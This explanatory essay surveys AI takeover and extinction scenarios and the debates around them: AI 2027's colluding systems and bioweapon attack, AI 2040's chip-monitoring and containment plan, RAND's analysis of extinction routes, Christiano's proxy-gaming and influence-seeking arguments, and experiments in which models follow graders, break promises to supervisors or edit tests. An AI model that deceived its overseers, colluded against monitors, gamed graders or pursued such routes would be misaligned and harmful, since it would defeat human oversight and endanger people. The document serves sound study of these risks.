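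In 2028 the leading Chinese AI recognizes what Agent-5 is doing, and the two secretly agree to support each other against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons. The governments create special economic zones in which AI plans production, and by the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month. In 2029 the two countries make peace on terms the AIs proposed. They replace both systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves its two predecessors' goals.

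Consensus-1 then waits, because waiting makes its victory more certain. Poverty ends and most diseases have cures. People know that the AI could overpower them, but they trust it more with every quiet week. By early 2030 its factories have filled the zones and need the land where people live. In mid-2030 it uses biological weapons that have already spread unnoticed to kill most people within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors.

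A story with this many steps is unlikely to come true exactly as written. If ten steps had to happen and each had an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all ten happening would be about 11%. That counts against this particular story more than against takeover in general, since other routes could also lead to takeover. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting the strategy of such systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. In November 2025 they noted that 2027 had been their most likely date for AI with general human-level ability, and that their median estimates had been somewhat later.

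Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the last step in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He called extinction by biological weapons "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes, and asked what would happen if both sides had AI superpowers. He wanted individuals to have loyal AI systems that run on their own machines. Kokotajlo answered in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the race ending nobody learns in time how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Academics or a small company might eventually manage it, but OpenBrain or its AI might sabotage them.

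The disagreement is therefore more about whether the other AI systems would help the attacker or the defenders than about biology. A world with such advanced medicine would probably have much better defenses against disease. In the race ending, though, the officials who would have to order those defenses take their advice from the attacker.

### When people do much of the work

Agent-5 has to be extremely capable partly because some of the people around it notice the problem, leak it and argue about it. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, starts from a weaker AI and a more careless civilization. It suggests that many takeover stories are aimed at a sceptic who assumes that humans would act sensibly.

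In the essay's scenario, the AI is slightly better than humans in the fields that matter, but it cannot quickly redesign itself into something far smarter. A competent civilization would catch it, but here a ministry orders a company to turn off its safety filters because they hurt industry, and another company skips a safety technique because it adds 2% to costs. Officials play down early warnings, even deaths. The AI hardly needs to trick anyone into helping, because some people find its goals exciting or see a profit in them. These people slowly develop a dangerous virus with the AI and partly document the work on public blogs, while those who object lack the power to stop it.

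The evidence for this carelessness is a list of embarrassing accidents at AI companies. At OpenAI, for example, a bug reversed a training signal while the team slept, and the model learned to write sexually explicit text. Accidents like this show that skilled organizations make elementary mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that a company would keep making them after people began to die.

A reader of the essay raised a more serious difficulty. An AI that cannot greatly improve itself is much less able to kill everyone, and AI development needs many things to keep working. The reader imagined bots that are good at hacking but bad at writing secure code. They fill the internet with scams and faulty software until it is almost unusable, people go back to paper, and chip production mostly stops. Such a disaster could end AI development with most of humanity still alive.

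Other readers hoped that a near miss with severe damage would frighten organizations into being careful. The essay's writer thought that most futures in which people survive include something like that. *Slopworld 2035* is an extreme story of human failure, in which AI less intelligent than people ruins humanity through hype, overconfidence and greed.

### *AI 2040* as an attempt to block the route

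Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. The scenario, in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and wrote part of its successor, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China agree to track down the world's AI chips and move them into data centers that both countries can inspect. The group behind the plan estimates that 98.5% of existing chips could be found. In the mid-2030s, the two countries pause development when AI systems are about as capable as the greatest human experts. They then spend roughly ten years using those systems to work out how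 to make stronger ones safe.

The safeguards target the early stages of a stealth takeover. The data centers' outside connections are so slow that copying a system out over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries watch each system and report anything suspicious to humans. Fast-growing, AI-assisted industry stays inside zones that all countries monitor. If a system escapes anyway, people are prepared to trade with it, which gives it less reason to fight.

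The plan relies partly on AI systems to monitor one another, and in *AI 2027* that arrangement fails. Agent-4 helps its successor fool the monitors, and the American and Chinese systems secretly reach a deal. Alexander answers that the pause keeps the systems weak enough to contain, but he accepts that none of the safeguards would contain a true superintelligence. The pause cannot last forever, because a country that hid the remaining 1.5% of chips might use them to build a dangerous system after more than a decade.

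Around 2040, once people are very sure that AI systems share their goals, they give the systems the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make everyday policy, but an aligned AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. This gives AI systems much of the power that Consensus-1 gains by deceit. The difference between the two scenarios is whether people have judged the systems' goals correctly, and people who had judged wrongly might not find out until it was too late.

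One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought the politics would fail much earlier. The plan depends on American leaders accepting by about 2028 that a race to superintelligence is under way and that the solution is a deal with China. The reader suspected that a government that believed this would simply take over the AI companies.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study, examined the final step. It came from RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, and its team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, described the study in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are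 too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. The researchers asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they defined success as the death of every human.

Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave some people alive. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* reports that RAND saw no way "at present" for AI to cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems. RAND thought this could change if militaries gave AI a part in launch decisions.

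The team judged pandemics to be a plausible extinction threat, although a very deadly disease would not be enough. In a world of 8.2 billion people, a disease that killed 99.99% would leave 820,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disease that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,200.

The researchers thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. If two diseases each spared one person in 10,000, and surviving them were independent, only about 80 people would survive both. In a real epidemic, though, someone who escapes the first disease by living on a remote island is likely to escape the second too. Vermeer identifies this as the main limitation, since communities would isolate themselves and the AI would have to find a way to reach them.

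Of the routes to extinction considered, altering the climate is the one that isolation would not protect people from. Warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move as far as the poles. Some other industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organize production on that scale without international monitors noticing.

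Vermeer lists four things that an AI would need to succeed by any of these routes:

- It must adopt extinction as an objective.
- It must gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It must persuade people to help, and hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It must keep operating without human support, because it would still have to find the survivors after society collapsed.

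An AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build a system with all four, perhaps unintentionally. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports the team's overall judgment that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity by itself but could still cause considerable devastation.

The results support Vermeer's claim that extinction would be very hard to bring about. They give less support to the original hypothesis, since two of the three routes remained possible in principle. The requirement that the AI aim at extinction comes from the routes the team chose. An indifferent AI could cause extinction without aiming to if its industry overheated the planet.

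### Extinction long after control is lost

Critics who work on existential risk replied that RAND had asked how hard it is to kill everyone, although an AI would first need only to win. They pointed to May 1940, when the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.013% of the country's population of some 9 million. After a comparable surrender to AI, the critics argued, extinction could follow by any means and over any length of time. They also saw no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND examined.

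The 820,000 survivors could rebuild the species if nobody interfered for several generations, but an AI that still controlled the planet could prevent their recovery or take its time hunting for them. The reply is strong on that point. One defender of the study noted that RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction and had not tried to reassure anyone about lesser disasters.

The Dutch example is also less helpful to the critics because the occupiers had uses for a living population, most of the Dutch survived, and foreign armies freed them five years later. Nobody would come to free a world under AI control. But extinction long after a takeover would still need a cause, such as the growth of the AI's industry, and an AI with nothing to fear from the survivors might not bother to kill them. We can also learn little from the example about how an AI would win in the first place, since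 the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, hold that extinction needs a separate argument from takeover, one that explains why intervention, adaptation and simple survival would all fail. A takeover could prevent intervention but still leave people able to adapt or survive. On this view, the critics have shown that people could lose everything that matters politically with few deaths, and that the survivors in RAND's analysis would not be safe, but they haven't shown that a takeover would usually end in extinction.

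### Why the robots come back

Robots do appear in these scenarios, mostly to do maintenance. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, which people currently supply. An AI that killed the staff of its power stations would soon stop running. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet attacks before it has its own industry, and the nuclear war probably destroys much of what it would need to build one.

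For an AI that wants to outlast people, then, automating the economy is harder than killing them. In *AI 2027* the robot factories operate for roughly two years before the attack. Kokotajlo and colleagues base their growth estimates partly on car factories, which produce about their own weight in cars in less than a year. A robot economy that started at a thousandth of the size of the human one would need ten doublings to catch up, which would take a decade at one doubling a year, or two and a half years at one every three months.

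This industry would not need to be secret. Companies would gladly buy machines that could maintain their data centers, and workers would buy the cheaper goods. The robot sector could outbid everyone else for land, security and lobbying. Displaced people might then feel that a powerful landlord was pushing them out, which is harder to resist than an invasion.

People who study the problem disagree about how many machines an AI would need. Some imagine an AI with one remote-controlled robot, a room full of equipment and solar panels on the roof. The robot builds a second from salvaged cars, the two build more, and the number keeps doubling. Others reply that each generation would be clumsier than the last and that the original would wear out. Electricity is probably a smaller obstacle than chips, since rooftop panels last 25 to 30 years, while making chips takes rare machines and long chains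 of specialized suppliers. An AI might use simpler, much slower methods that no company would pay for, but nobody has shown that a few robots could carry them out.

Yudkowsky's version of the danger has relied on the AI getting around this problem by designing microscopic machines that copy themselves. They would be hidden, multiply quickly and not depend on human industry. Many people find them the least believable part of the story. Ordinary robots are more believable, but they take years to build and everyone can see them.

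### The dispute over physical bottlenecks

The argument about physical details became public in 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of its work. Gulf News reported that Coxon admitted it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". In a story carried by Scripps News, CNN asked both sides how software could kill 8.3 billion people.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, doubted the biological route. He compared designing an organism to building with Lego without instructions, where one piece out of order can bring down the whole model. If designing organisms were easy, he argued, designing drugs would be easy too. He pointed out that plans for chemical weapons are freely available online, yet such weapons are rare because laws and police control the supply of their ingredients.

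Larsen, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, answered that the AI could trick a person into making and releasing a virus. Many researchers already ask AI systems which experiments to run. Soares suggested that an AI able to improve itself might work without human help in an automated laboratory.

Larsen's answer deals with the AI's inability to do physical work itself, but it does not answer Xing's main point. A deceived scientist would still have to get through the same failed experiments as any other. Greater intelligence would probably reduce the number of failures, but nobody knows by how much. Xing's point about policing assumes that the authorities are independent of the AI. This makes it a good reply in the case of a newly escaped system with few resources, but a much weaker one in the case of Consensus-1, which has captured governments and owns factories around the world.

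Some experts had similar doubts about the nuclear route. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, noted that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Even Stuxnet had to enter on a USB drive. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, who sits on the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said few people in AI know anything about nuclear weapons. He accepted that AI amplifies some dangers of nuclear war but thought the real risk still came from the weapons themselves. He suggested that programmers are easily seduced by bringing a machine to life, and so expect its progress to have no limits.

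Soares replied that he worries about an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own weapons, or something more advanced, rather than one that takes people's nuclear weapons. Xing called appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", acceptable in conversation but not as a basis for laws, which need a chain of physical evidence.

Soares's position is reasonable in that a novice can safely predict defeat by a chess program without knowing which moves it will play. But that prediction relies on many earlier games, played on a board where every piece is visible. There is no record of contests between superintelligences and civilizations, and learning the rules of the physical world often requires slow experiments. Larsen and his colleagues have at least written down a sequence of moves, so critics such as Buterin can challenge particular ones.

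Soares expects the decisive moment to pass unnoticed, when robots can build the factories and power supplies needed to make more robots. Tesla has repeatedly missed its own dates for selling its Optimus robots and is nowhere near having them build one another. Soares wants people to stop before that point, while Xing wants measurable evidence before governments act. Both would benefit from measuring how much of the work of making robots, chips and electricity still needs human labor.

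## Systems that pursue what can be measured

Sable and Agent-4 deceive the people around them, but people could also lose control to AI systems that have no plan against anyone and do very well at tasks that are slightly wrong. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways this could end. Civilization could go out "with a whimper", as AI keeps getting better at hitting measurable targets and people gradually lose the ability to change course. It could also go out "with a bang", when systems that have quietly gathered influence stop cooperating during a crisis.

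Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, offered this as a more realistic picture than the caricature of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. It covers only failures of intent alignment, his term for building systems that try to do what their users want. He assumed progress would be slow enough for companies and governments to use AI widely before anything went badly wrong. With faster progress, he expected events to look more like the caricature, and the same problems to arise inside a single laboratory.

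### When the measure takes over

Christiano argues that machine learning will widen the gap between how well we can pursue goals with quick, measurable results and how well we can pursue goals without them, because it can search through a huge number of actions for the ones that improve a measured result. For example, a campaigner who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and send more of the ones that work. Trial and error is little help to a friend who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the friend has succeeded.

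A proxy goal is a measurable stand-in for what people want, such as reported crime in place of actual crime. Proxies work tolerably well while the people using them also care about the real thing. Christiano expects them to come apart from it as optimization gets stronger, and gives examples from four parts of society:

| Who relies on AI | Proxy goal | Where it leads |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | Profit | Manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
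| Investors who want to change the world | Their impression of having an effect | Advisers who persuade them that they have had one |
| Police | Few complaints and a reported sense of security | Hiding failures, suppressing complaints and coercing citizens |
| Lawmakers | The appearance of solving problems | Convincing stories, and a public less able to see its problems |

People would notice the early failures. One reader of the post imagined a system that cuts reported crime by making the report forms longer, which officials would soon spot and forbid. Christiano agrees that such fixes would work for a while. But as the economy gets more complicated, finding the flaws becomes too hard for unaided humans, so they hand that job to AI. That AI also needs a measurable target. Eventually, millions of systems would oppose a large reform because it would worsen their measured results.

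There may be no date when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Educated people would sincerely disagree, because incomes really would be rising and the systems' behavior would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Much of the public would sense a problem, but their attempts at reform would be poorly aimed. A country that stopped using the systems would fall behind economically and militarily. Human intentions would gradually become just one of many influences on society, and a fairly weak one.

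### How much of a measured gain is real

Christiano gives no figures, but a standard statistical model shows how a score and its purpose separate. Suppose a company asks an AI to propose plans and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve centered on zero. The expected true value of a plan with score *s* is then

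*s* × var(value) / (var(value) + var(error)),

where var is the variance, the square of the spread. If value and error have the same spread, the fraction is 1/(1 + 1), so half of a measured gain is real. If the error's spread is three times as large, its variance is nine times as large, and only 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth, is real.

The AI can also propose more plans. The table gives the winning plan's average score and true value, in units of the spread of true value.

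| Plans compared | Score, equal spreads | True value, equal spreads | Score, error spread three times larger | True value, error spread three times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

With the noisier measure, going from ten plans to a million raises the score by more than 10 points and real value by about 1 point, so the company is still better off for having searched. When a measure's errors follow a bell curve, real value can fall well short of the score, but searching more plans never does harm.

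That changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than on a bell curve, though still rare. Loopholes tend to produce such errors. Suppose that doubling the size of an error makes it only four times rarer, while true value still follows a bell curve with a spread of 1. A plan truly worth 20 is then practically impossible, but an error of 20 is merely unusual, so error accounts for almost all of any very high score. The expected true value of a high-scoring plan is roughly 3 divided by its score, or about 0.15 for a score of 20 and 0.03 for a score of 100. Past a certain point, searching harder finds bigger loopholes and the top-scoring plan gets worse, until it is worth no more than a plan picked at random. This happens because the errors have heavier tails than true value does. If brilliant plans were as common as huge loopholes, a very high score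 would again suggest a valuable plan.

Even in this case, the company only wastes its effort. A proxy does damage when a system can create the error itself and doing so sets back the real goal. Imagine a police force with 100 spare hours. Ten hours of prevention stop one crime, and so one complaint, while one hour of discouraging victims from reporting removes one complaint and has no effect on crime. To minimize complaints, the force spends all 100 hours discouraging victims. Complaints fall by 100, and the ten crimes it could have prevented still happen. Christiano's examples are of this type, and they don't depend on a rare loophole.

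Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At those figures, each release involves more than twice as much activity as before, and a manager who counted activity would greatly overstate what AI had achieved. The gap does not show that anyone gamed the count, since reviewing code and deciding what to build may take as long as they used to. Releases are also only a proxy for usefulness, because a released program may help nobody.

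Proxies also cause trouble in AI safety rules. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss as a speed limit for the industry. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further on tasks, so lower is better. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, describes the December 4, 2026 reply from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss (0.902 to 0.904), yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so the limit would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Kaplan cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. He added that a limit on pretraining could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which rewards a system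 for succeeding at practice tasks, and that flawed tasks can teach a system to chase scores.

### Systems that seek influence

In Christiano's second scenario, training tries many slightly different versions of a system and keeps those that score well. Once the versions understand the world well enough, one that wants influence will also score well, because good scores are how it gains influence. Christiano later gave the example of a system that wants paperclips in the very long run. It can work out that it should do well in training to get paperclips later, and training will then keep it.

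Christiano did not know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal that developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes a successful system gradually, so the system might come to pursue roughly the right goal while it was still too simple to benefit from scheming. This only partly reassured him, because if a more sophisticated system still understood the goal imperfectly, seeking slightly more influence would raise its score as much as understanding the goal slightly better. He thought influence-seeking was very plausible by default. He also considered it possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost every time even if developers worked hard to prevent it.

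Such systems would be hard to remove, since good behavior gains them more power, as it does for Agent-4. Overseers have to understand more than the systems they police, so once AI is more sophisticated than humans, the overseers must be AI as well. Training would put the same pressure on these overseers.

At first, the influence-seeking systems would make themselves useful, though occasionally one would fail visibly. An automated company might run off with the money, or a police system might start seizing resources and resist when officials tried to retire it. People would understand the general danger but would not know how large it was, and relying less on AI would be expensive. If they handled the small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that frightened them into doing more.

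Eventually people depend on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system may then expect to gain more from the aftermath of a breakdown than from good behavior. Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock makes a few systems go wrong, which puts the others in situations unlike anything in their training, and more of them fail. Frightened people make the situation worse. Economies recover from ordinary disasters, but this one leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that humans probably can't get rid of.

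The catastrophe could also happen without visible destruction. Military leaders might issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. They would panic and respond, but their response would depend on the same automated systems. Christiano added that any precise account of a catastrophe, including his own, is very unlikely to come true as told.

### Does training produce systems like this?

Researchers can't yet run experiments on a system that waits years for a crisis, but they have studied a simpler, related behavior called reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader (the automated process that scores its answers) will reward, and acts on that even when its developers want something else. This is hard to detect because graders mostly reward what developers want, so a model looks well behaved whether or not it is reward-seeking.

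Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader by changing what it believes the grader prefers. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and transcripts and trained copies of the model on them. In one set, the grader likes Python code with double quotation marks and OpenAI's leadership likes single ones. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well in Python, so a copy that switches style to match the grader is following the grader.

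The team applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later stages sided with the grader more than the earlier ones did. The results changed much less between stages when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law. The model had therefore not just become more responsive to any authority it read about.

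A second test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then either break the promise or fail its coding task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, while the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want finished tasks. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

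| Stage of training | Grader rewards finished tasks | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It stopped lying when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, although in that version its developers' leaders preferred a finished task, so its honesty depended on the preferences of whoever gave the rewards.

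Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. When the models chose between two coding styles, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the increase was weaker on some tests than on others. The results also may not be typical. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate them on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This null result is useful but hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably,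 and they warned that finding nothing in a new model could mean either that it does not seek reward or that the setup was poor.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the problem may stay within limits. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst training tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on graded work. When it saw no sign of grading, it behaved as well as the ordinary model and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that its work would be graded and making a grader visible to it.

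None of these models is an influence-seeker in Christiano's sense. A model that pursues only the score on its current task has no reason to wait years for a crisis. However, a model might also seek reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals or gaining influence later, and Højmark and colleagues say their definition does not distinguish this from seeking reward for its own sake. The studies support an earlier step in Christiano's argument, that a model can behave well in training for reasons other than the ones its developers hoped for.

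### Why such traits spread

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it directly. Biologists describe a similar process with the Price equation. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in a trait's average level over one generation as the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. Suppose that 20% of a model's answers include reasoning about the grader. These answers succeed 60% of the time and the rest 50%, and each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their success. After one round, the share that includes reasoning about the grader is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.40), or about 23%. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches about 91% after 20 rounds.

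Reasoning about the grader may accompany success without causing it. For example, more careful answers might both succeed more often and happen to mention the grader. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) call this effect hitchhiking and derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning. When they trained language models with a common method, the equation's estimates closely matched the changes they measured.

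Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework that splits the change in a trait into the effects of separate training pressures. Developers could then see which pressure is making a bad trait more common and deal with the cause. Tests on several training setups and models supported the framework.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, a system attempts each task either by using a skill specific to that kind of task or by reasoning about the grader, and practice improves whichever approach it used. With only one kind of task, reasoning about the grader becomes dominant if it starts out more effective or improves faster. With many kinds, practice at guessing what graders will reward on one kind also helps with the others, so enough variety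 can make this approach dominant even if the system almost never used it at the start. This holds only if reasoning about graders gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that getting better at one approach never helps with the other.

One reader pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. Varied training ought to spread any generally useful trait, including good ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models* reports an attempt to use this. The researchers added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness to a model's usual training, and it improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including some that measure deception. This is evidence that good traits can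 spread and counter bad ones, but it is less conclusive than the figure suggests, because a capable reward-seeker would also do well on a benchmark it recognized as a test.

### Institutions already chase numbers

Tobias Baumann, who studies risks of future suffering, asked Christiano why powerful AI would make this worse. People in organizations already aim at what is easy to measure, and companies seek influence, yet others usually keep them in check to some degree. Baumann thought a system with general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that he was describing what is most likely to go wrong, not a necessary feature of AI. As he understood it, machine learning mostly consists of trying many things and doing more of what works. He thought going beyond this approach would in some sense require solving alignment.

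The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made almost the opposite complaint. He thought the first scenario read like a description of current events, and he asked what people should do if it had already happened.

Both are right that the mechanism is old. But a police department that fakes its figures still employs officers who know what is happening on the streets, and some of them talk to journalists. An automated department might employ nobody who knew, or nobody with a reason to talk. Baumann's objection is therefore strongest while people remain inside the institutions.

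The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was more hopeful. He somewhat expected the first problem to be solved by default, because people would use AI to improve their own reasoning as it became more capable. Carl Shulman, who also works on AI risk, thought a society could not stay in partial control of its future for long. If its AI were fairly well aligned, people would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and undo harms such as manipulation for clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

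Another reader answered that somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people asked them for help with alignment. People could rely on that help if they could check the answers, but then supervising the systems would already have been fairly easy. Christiano's list of proxies raises a similar problem for Shah. It is much easier to measure whether people feel less uncertain than whether they know more about the world, so an AI adviser trained on user satisfaction would learn to make people feel less uncertain. Better reasoning could still help in fields where mistakes show up quickly, such as engineering, but it would help least with questions like whether Alice would make a good leader.

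### Would influence-seekers risk a crash?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted the second scenario. He argued that the systems with the most influence would have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they should police one another and strengthen the safeguards. He compared them with heads of government. The world might not recover if every leader launched a coup at once, but that does not make simultaneous coups likely.

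Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had proposed an early digital currency, answered with the example of China's warlord era in the early twentieth century, when many military commanders seized territory for themselves without much coordination. Dai thought most leaders today don't attempt coups because they would gain nothing better than the power they already hold. But an influence-seeking AI might expect people to take its influence back eventually. It might also expect to seize human property in the confusion, or expect frightened people to give it more power to deal with the crisis.

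Ngo thought a catastrophe depended on whether the systems that would gain from it could cooperate against those that would not. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. Dai expected the systems to become that powerful sooner or later unless someone solved alignment. Dai also thought that if they never caused a crash, it would probably be because they expected to control most of the universe anyway, which would be nearly as bad. Ngo replied that he was mostly questioning whether things would go badly in this particular way.

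Each influence-seeker also has a reason to act before its rivals do, but acting too early warns everybody else. Premature attempts could give people the warning that Christiano feared they would not get.

Ngo later reread the post looking for examples of what influence-seeking systems might do and found it vague. Christiano does not say whether the systems would need to control armies or basic infrastructure, or how closely they would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. Ngo came to think the scenario less likely. This is a fair criticism of the cascade, the step Christiano describes in the least detail. It applies less to the claim about selection, which the experiments on reward-seeking have since made easier to test.

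### Robot armies after all

*What failure looks like* appealed to readers who wanted an alternative to the *Terminator* films, and some took it to mean that no robots would seize the world. Shulman complained that the wording misled them. He argued that all effective armies would be robotic by then, so AI systems in conflict with people would have a military force that humanity could not beat. He quoted a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which described the first scenario as human irrelevance and the second as a massive breakdown after which persuasive machines go on giving advice. The article also took "influence" to mean influence over other people, as when a startup wins over investors. Shulman said it referred to systems increasing their own power and numbers, and that training would select for such systems much as evolution selects living things that survive and spread.

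Christiano agreed that Vox had made this mistake, and said that control of the military was a central example of what he meant by influence. He also corrected the article's claim that influence-seeking is dangerous because it makes an AI worse at its intended job. He said the danger is that such systems will eventually be in conflict with humans and may be much more powerful. He accepted that "lots of obvious destruction" had been an understatement. But he stood by the scenario in which leaders give orders that nobody carries out, because there are easier ways to lose than a clean war, and failure would probably come before any robot army could defeat a united humanity.

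The two disagreed more about the first scenario. Christiano thought developers could probably build systems that avoid killing people, for instance by training them to act in ways that would look acceptable on video to human judges. When things had gone wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the problem would lie in facts too complicated for people to follow. Shulman reminded Christiano that he had himself written about systems that tamper with the cameras. Christiano replied that he expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe, so he thought the most likely failures were near misses in which people had at least prevented the crudest tricks. Tampering usually involves intermediate steps, which a weaker AI could catch and penalize.

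He then conceded that a robot takeover would follow soon afterward, perhaps within about a year, because AI progress would be so fast by then. In hindsight, the period he had described might seem very short. He had focused on it because it contained the last chances to change the outcome, and because people who picture killer robots think the solution is to tell AI not to kill anyone. Shulman still expected one extreme or the other within any one country, but he could imagine a divided world in which, for example, AI systems and their robot armies took over the United States and China while Japan's AI systems and robots remained under human control.

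Christiano later clarified that he counts catastrophic versions of getting what you measure as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, which he thinks is the main way the problem would become permanent. On that view, people can fix bad measures until the systems that benefit from them have both the motive and the power to prevent it.

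## Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their civilization even if each AI system did roughly what its owner asked, unlike the systems in *What failure looks like*, which cause trouble by pursuing the wrong measure. They use "gradual disempowerment" to mean that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, with no coordinated seizure of power. They expect the loss to be global and permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe, and they consider extinction a plausible result.

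### Why institutions serve people

Governments, markets and cultures give people much of what they want, though not everyone and not always. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons for this. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, since a company needs workers and customers, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a religion needs living believers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that, at least for governments, this dependence matters even more than elections do. It is easy to overlook because no country has ever been able to run without its people.

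The paper gives the example of buying a coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply it mostly to earn money, and the customer can pay because she sells work of her own, so she gets her coffee without anyone in the chain having to care about her. Labor has received about 60% of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of that output.

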